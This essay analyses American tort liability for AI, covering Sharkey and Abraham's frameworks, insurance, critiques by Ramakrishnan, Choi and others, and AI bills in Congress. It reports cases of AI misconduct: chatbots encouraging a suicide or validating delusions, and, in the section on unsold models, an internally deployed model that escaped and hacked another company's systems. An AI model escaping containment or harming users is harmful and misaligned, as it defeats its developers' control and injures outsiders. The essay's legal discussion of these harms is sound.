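Sharkey also expects insurance companies to help set safety standards. An insurer that covers many AI companies can compare the claims against them and learn which precautions work. It can then charge careful companies less, or advise its customers on how to reduce their risks, which she and Abraham call "coaching". An early example she mentions is IDx-DR, an AI system that detects a diabetic eye disease. Its developer agrees to cover doctors who use the system, and it carries malpractice insurance, the kind that doctors buy, rather than products liability insurance.

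Coaching works only if the insurer knows something its customer does not. That is plausible for a small clinic with an AI scanner, but much less so for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff know more about their models than any insurer does.

Insurers might also refuse to cover AI under their general policies. When strict products liability arrived in 1965, standard business policies covered it automatically because they already covered almost any accidental injury or property damage. Insurers instead offered cyber coverage first as an optional addition and later as a separate policy. Sharkey points out that they must invest a lot in a new kind of policy before they earn any premiums. If AI coverage develops like cyber coverage, companies that decide not to buy it will get no coaching from insurers, and some may be unable to pay the people they injure.

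### Would companies stop looking for risks?

Sharkey's argument depends on liability making companies look for danger. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that liability can also discourage them from looking. For example, a developer might be deciding whether to study how long chatbot conversations affect people with delusions. If the study finds harm, an injured user can later use it to show that the chatbot caused the injury and that the company knew about the danger. The company might then have to pay punitive damages as well as compensation. Without the study, the user has to find the evidence somewhere else.

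The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. The company could therefore be less likely to be held liable if it chooses the riskier kind of release.

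Manufacturers of cars and chemicals have similar reasons to avoid bad news, but regulators can require them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan says AI has no comparable regime. California and New York now require large developers to adopt safety protocols for extreme risks, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, but those laws probably do little about a chatbot giving someone the wrong drug dose.

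Sharkey notes that courts have required makers of drugs and medical devices to do reasonable testing. A company could be liable for deliberately avoiding it. But the injured person may still have to show what a proper test would have found, which is difficult when nobody has done one.

Ramakrishnan's objection is strong against relying on liability alone, but he does not want to abolish liability. He would keep negligence as the main basis for claims, and suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause. He also wants outside experts or officials to have the power to check what developers are doing. In September 2024, the month of Sharkey's Lawfare essay, he had argued in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now writes that highly dangerous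 capabilities are emerging while people still understand AI safety poorly, and he no longer thinks it is safe to wait until regulators know more before addressing the worst risks. Liability is also a weak deterrent against disasters that would bankrupt the developer, because a company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than that, whether it causes $10 billion in damage or $200 billion.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, who reviewed Sharkey's essay for Jotwell in 2025, worries more about ordinary business decisions. She considers the framework a useful stopgap but fears developers will "break things and pay damages later". In the earlier example of the chatbot that gives wrong doses, a developer facing strict liability would rather pay $5 million for injuries than $6 million for a safeguard. An economist might call that choice efficient, but people would still be injured.

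Ajunwa also doubts that ordinary people can match the developers' lawyers, and argues that tort law cannot compensate harm that nobody can quantify. The second point is slightly too strong, since the jury in K.G.M.'s case put a figure on anxiety and depression. It is more convincing when a chatbot spreads demeaning stereotypes about a group, or when someone might misuse leaked private data years later. If nobody can win a claim over such harms, the feedback loop never starts.

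### Slow cases and private settlements

Jim Dempsey objects that courts are too slow. Writing about insecure software, he argued that the threat was too urgent to leave to "the pace of common law", with judges working out standards over many years and often contradicting one another. Sharkey replies in a footnote that he ignores the information lawsuits produce, but that information may also come too late to be much use.

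Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged the teenager's suicide. The chatbot used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and had already begun to replace by the time the family sued. But the complaint immediately made public an allegation that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Lawsuits can publicise accusations within days, but finding out whether they are true may take years.

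Most civil cases settle before trial, as Garcia's did, and the parties often keep the terms and much of the evidence confidential. The company learns what the problem cost and may fix it. Other developers and regulators can read the complaint and the judge's rulings, but they may not see the internal documents that would show what went wrong. A settlement can be the best result for a grieving family but leave regulators with very little information.

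### Who would use the evidence?

For the lung scanner, the FDA can act on what a lawsuit reveals. But it regulates only some health care AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Sharkey expects the FDA to oversee a product like ChatGPT if a company sells it to doctors for diagnosis. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, which set no rules, asking for public comments on how it should evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

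Millions of people ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms, but no federal agency has a similar responsibility for those products. If a lawsuit uncovers a dangerous flaw in one, the developer can fix it and a legislature might respond, but no regulator has the job of deciding whether every other developer should make the same change.

Sharkey's framework therefore does not support an argument that some technology investors made in 2026. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of AI companies, faults Joe Lonsdale for using the case for liability as an argument against regulation, and David Sacks for promoting the interview in which he did so. The idea had come up at a Senate hearing in 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus, who was testifying, said that lawsuits could take a decade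 or more, and Hawley asked whether he really thought they would be slower than Congress. Marcus says Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

Sharkey agrees with Lonsdale that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but her framework needs a regulator to learn from the lawsuits. Without one, courts could still compensate people and discourage some carelessness, but the transitional period would never end.

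## Should one liability rule cover every kind of AI?

In her 2024 essay, Sharkey defended products liability against two alternatives. Ryan Abbott wanted courts to judge an AI system much as they would a person, and Bryan Choi wanted courts to judge the professionals who trained it. Two years later, she and Kenneth Abraham argued against applying any single rule to all AI.

### Judging the machine like a driver

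In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that the supplier of a self-driving car that causes a crash is probably strictly liable, whereas a person who causes the same crash is liable only if careless. Holding suppliers of machines to a stricter rule than the people those machines could replace discourages the machines' use, even where they would save lives. He cites figures showing that human error plays a part in 94% of American crashes and that more than 37,000 people die on the roads each year.

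Abbott would apply negligence once a supplier shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then judge the machine's conduct rather than its design, and the supplier would be liable if the machine had acted unreasonably. Once computers are clearly safer than people, he thinks courts should measure human drivers against the computer, so a driver could do their best and still be liable.

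Sharkey replies that he overestimates how strict products liability is, since most courts judge designs by weighing risks against benefits. (She describes his point as that strict liability requires no proof of intent. Negligence does not require it either.) She also thinks products liability gives manufacturers a better reason to improve. A company whose cars already drove better than people could still be liable for leaving out a change that would slightly reduce the risk across a whole fleet.

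She is right about design claims, and this removes much of the inconsistency. The two tests can still produce different results, though not always in the way Abbott fears. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a cyclist against a low sun, and a careful human would have missed her too. The supplier owes nothing under Abbott's test, but may well owe damages under the risk-utility test if a $50 sensor would have detected her. Now suppose the car brakes hard on a clear highway because it mistakes a shadow for a wall, and another driver runs into it. No careful human would do that, so the supplier pays under Abbott's test, even if no affordable design change would have prevented the mistake. Under the risk-utility test it might pay nothing. Products liability holds suppliers to a higher standard where engineering can exceed human ability, which seems right.

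Sharkey's reply to Abbott is weaker where she relies on consumer expectations. She writes that a manufacturer could be liable if people came to expect self-driving cars to be inhumanly safe. A technology would then face more liability because it had earned a good reputation, which is close to Abbott's original worry.

### Judging the people who train the model

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) objects to treating AI as either a person or a product because both approaches neglect the people who made it. He examines how "AI modelers" choose a learning algorithm, prepare data and test the result. He finds that much of this work still depends on trial and error, and that even competent modelers will build systems that sometimes hurt people.

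Doctors are in a similar position, and the law judges them by a malpractice standard. The jury decides whether the doctor departed from customary practice in the field, and cannot substitute its own view of what was reasonable. Sharkey presents Choi as an advocate of this standard for AI, but he thinks an occupation should get such deference only if society cannot do without it, and he doubted that AI had become that essential. For the near term he prefers strict liability, which is harsher on developers than Sharkey's own proposal.

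Choi compares AI with early aviation. Lawmakers once classed flying as ultrahazardous and imposed strict liability for crashes, but this approach faded as planes became safer. He expects liability for AI to change in a similar way, with malpractice eventually governing matters of professional judgement and ordinary negligence governing anything on which experts can agree. His premise that deep learning was only beginning to enter common use is already out of date, as Ramakrishnan describes models already being used as programmers, research assistants and customer service agents. By Choi's own reasoning, the case for strict liability weakens as people come to depend on AI.

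Sharkey answers Choi's criticism of products liability by pointing out that a developer's choices about data and testing can be evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on a finished product will distort how jurors weigh those choices. Under California's standard instruction on design defects, jurors consider the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative design. Suppose a developer gives its chatbot sensible instructions but never tests how it responds to people with delusions, and the chatbot turns out to encourage the delusions. That tendency emerged in training without anyone designing it. The real complaint is that the developer didn't test for it, and a juror could easily get lost trying to imagine the alternative design. Under California's negligence instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, which is a much clearer question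 here.

But the design instruction also gives claimants a considerable advantage. Once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing their harm, they win unless the defendant proves that its benefits outweigh its risks. When the defendant holds nearly all the evidence, shifting the burden of proof in this way may help an injured person more than a clearer question would. Sharkey's reply is therefore a reason to keep products liability available, but not a reason to give up negligence.

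### The black-box problem

Choi was partly responding to the black-box problem, the difficulty of seeing how or why an AI system produced a given output. A neural network can contain billions of numbers, and even its developer may not be able to trace a bad answer through them. If nobody can say what went wrong, proving fault might seem impossible.

Abraham, a tort and insurance scholar at the University of Virginia, used to be among the pessimists. In 2019 he and Robert Rabin predicted that highly automated cars would put "overwhelming stress" on traditional tort analysis (quoted in Ramakrishnan) because trials would become expensive arguments about obscure engineering failures. They proposed a no-fault system instead.

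Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic in *Untangling AI Liability*, a draft dated February 2026 that the *California Law Review* is due to publish in 2027. They argue that many existing standards, including negligence and design defect, do not require looking inside the system, because they depend on conduct or outcomes rather than a "state of mind".

For example, if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at dusk, a jury can compare its crash rate at dusk with that of other cars. The jury can also consider whether the company tested the car in poor light and whether a better sensor would have helped. It doesn't need to know what the network was doing in the last second before the crash. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about human drivers, whom courts judge without fully understanding how the brain works.

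In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness, not just its product, caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test and its chatbot later gave someone dangerous advice, the claimant must show that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan discusses law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that developers should face strict liability because the opacity of AI models will often make this too difficult to prove.

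Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed this requirement before. When a company fails to give a warning, some courts presume that the injured person would have followed one. He also cites a 1998 ruling that Calabresi wrote as a federal appeals judge. Under that ruling, if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This would make the black box less of an obstacle in the chatbot case, but claimants would still depend on a judge's generosity, and Calabresi's version of the rule may be unusually favourable to them.

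### Why Abraham and Sharkey want several rules

Abraham and Sharkey consider the choice between uniform and diverse rules a bigger challenge than AI's black box problem. They write that American tort law has moved over centuries from a great variety of rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. They think the law needs to move in the other direction for AI, with negligence, products liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme applying depending on the use of AI or the kind of harm.

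They reject treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service subject to negligence, and giving all of it immunity modelled on Section 230. Each of these uniform approaches, they write, "will, more often than not, be unworkable".

This narrows Sharkey's earlier position considerably. In 2024 she called a products liability lens "the most promising approach" to reducing the risks of AI, without limiting the claim to certain uses. She now says that treating all AI as a product usually won't work. She still believes courts can handle most of these cases with existing tort law or small changes to it, and the design defect standard remains one of her main tools. She also still wants liability to work alongside regulation and insurance.

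The new position is less radical than it sounds, because much of the variety that Abraham and Sharkey want already exists. The law treats physical injury differently from damage to reputation. Nobody thinks newspapers need a single liability rule, for example. If a newspaper's delivery van hits someone, the victim sues for negligence, and if its front page falsely calls someone a thief, the victim sues for defamation.

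If different kinds of AI fall under different liability rules, the same injury could be treated differently depending on which kind caused it. A patient might take a fatal dose of a drug because a hospital's diagnostic system recommended it, or because a general chatbot did. If one claim falls under products liability and the other under negligence, lawyers will argue over which kind of system it was before anyone considers whether it was safe. That would repeat the dispute over products and services, with more categories. Abraham and Sharkey treat it as an open question whether tort law can use such different approaches for what looks like one subject.

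### A car, a companion and a false accusation

In their abstract, Abraham and Sharkey give self-driving cars and chatbots as examples of early AI cases. They do not tie either to a single rule there, but their approach suggests some answers.

A self-driving car is the easiest case for products liability because it is a mass-produced physical object, the injury is physical, and crash statistics make it possible to compare designs. A legislature could still choose a different rule. Mark Geistfeld suggested in 2017, as Choi summarises him, that there might be no liability for an automated car at least twice as safe as a human driver. Such a rule would be predictable, and manufacturers could more easily insure against the remaining liability, but it would leave many victims uncompensated. If every car in the country were exactly twice as safe, Abbott's figure of 37,000 deaths a year would still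 be about 18,500. The no-fault scheme that Abraham and Rabin proposed in 2019 would avoid that problem, and it could count as one of the "legislatively-created approaches" in Abraham's new article.

A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, probably needs more than one rule. Products liability fits a claim about a missing age check, as in the Character.AI litigation, while negligence fits a claim that the company ignored signs of trouble after release. Neither works well if the user suffers emotional harm without physical injury. Ramakrishnan would extend negligence to emotional or economic harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Spending weeks persuading a lonely teenager to cut off his family might qualify, but merely being cold to him would not. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict products liability for some especially alarming behaviour,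 such as actively validating a user's obviously psychotic delusions.

Products liability is a poor fit when a chatbot falsely tells people that a local accountant has a conviction for fraud. The accountant has lost clients and reputation, and Sharkey had already distinguished such losses from classic products liability harms. Abraham and Sharkey name defamation, along with invasion of privacy, as a way to avoid the black-box problem. A politician or celebrity would find defamation harder to prove, because American constitutional law requires them to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A court would then have to decide whose knowledge counts when no human at the company has seen the sentence. A private person like the accountant usually faces a lower standard, so the company's failure to fix a known problem with false accusations might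 be enough.

### Harm from a model that nobody sold

Ramakrishnan reports that an AI model deployed inside the company that developed it has already escaped and broken into another company's systems on its own. Such a case is not among the examples in Abraham and Sharkey's abstract, and it is the most awkward one for Sharkey's 2024 framework. The developer would almost certainly be the cheapest cost avoider, since it controls the model and the victim may not know the model exists. But products liability applies only to someone who sells or otherwise distributes a product. If the developer kept the model for its own use, it has not sold or distributed it, so the question of whether AI counts as a product never arises.

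Ramakrishnan identifies several similar gaps. A thief might steal a dangerous model from a developer with poor security. A developer might give a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there. A developer might also publish a model's weights for free with no commercial purpose. Products liability probably covers none of these, however careless the developer was.

Courts could define distribution more broadly, as some have done to cover leased goods. But products liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, and Ramakrishnan warns that a broader definition could cover people it was never meant to. If a developer's free release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a small app on the model might also be liable for the model's defects.

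Negligence does not require a sale, so the hacked company could argue that the developer failed to contain its model properly. But hacking often causes purely financial loss, for which negligence law frequently gives no remedy, and the company may have no access to evidence about the developer's precautions. Ramakrishnan's proposals address both problems. His extended duty would cover economic harm from behaviour that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as breaking into a computer system. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. Courts already draw a similar inference when a product malfunctions, and Geistfeld wants to make malfunction central to strict products liability, but his version would still require a product that someone had distributed.

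### Treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous

Another way to cover unsold models is to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous (or "abnormally dangerous") activity, like blasting with explosives. Someone who carries on such an activity is liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, even after taking every reasonable precaution, and the victim does not need to show that anyone sold a product. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson as defending this approach for catastrophic harm from AI.

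Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability, partly because developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model would bring the public $100 million in benefits and earn its developer $20 million, but cause $30 million in injuries that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, even though the benefits far exceed the harm. Under negligence, the developer would release it, and the injured people would bear the $30 million. Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability would make developers even more reluctant to look for evidence of harm, and that judges might quietly consider fault anyway when the cause of an injury was uncertain.

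These are good reasons not to apply the rule to every chatbot, but they are less convincing for an agent that breaks out during an internal test. The public may eventually benefit from what the developer learns, but the hacked company gets nothing from the test and had no chance to refuse the risk. Strict liability limited to such escapes would be close to the law's old treatment of explosives. It would also fit Abraham and Sharkey's general approach, though they do not propose it in their abstract.

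Insurance could limit how far any of these rules can go. Abraham and Sharkey plan to use the availability of insurance to help decide how much liability is reasonable. That makes sense, because a damages award is worth little if the defendant cannot pay it. But insurers set their prices partly by what courts are likely to award, so if courts waited to see what insurers would cover, each could end up waiting for the other.

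The American Law Institute may give courts more guidance. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld says the institute's AI liability project aims to find "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". Topics under discussion include whether AI is a product or a service, and how to divide liability among model developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and end users.

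### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring products liability claims under federal law, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* places the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists it only as "Introduced".

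The bill combines several standards under one label, though it resembles the uniform approach that Abraham and Sharkey reject. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design, for inadequate instructions or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The first ground is essentially negligence. Businesses that deploy AI would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which would help claimants. Its effect is less clear for someone harmed by a model that was never released, since at least one of the four grounds requires a sale.

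Other proposals target particular dangers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill covers hacking rather than defective products, so it seems better suited than the AI LEAD Act to the escaped agent. Rozen reported in September that Senate negotiators were also discussing whether to require AI companies to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks" (2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). If Congress passed measures like these one at a time, the result would be closer to Abraham and Sharkey's mixture of rules than to a single law for all AI. Passing them may be difficult, since Hawley's support for new AI regulation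 puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).
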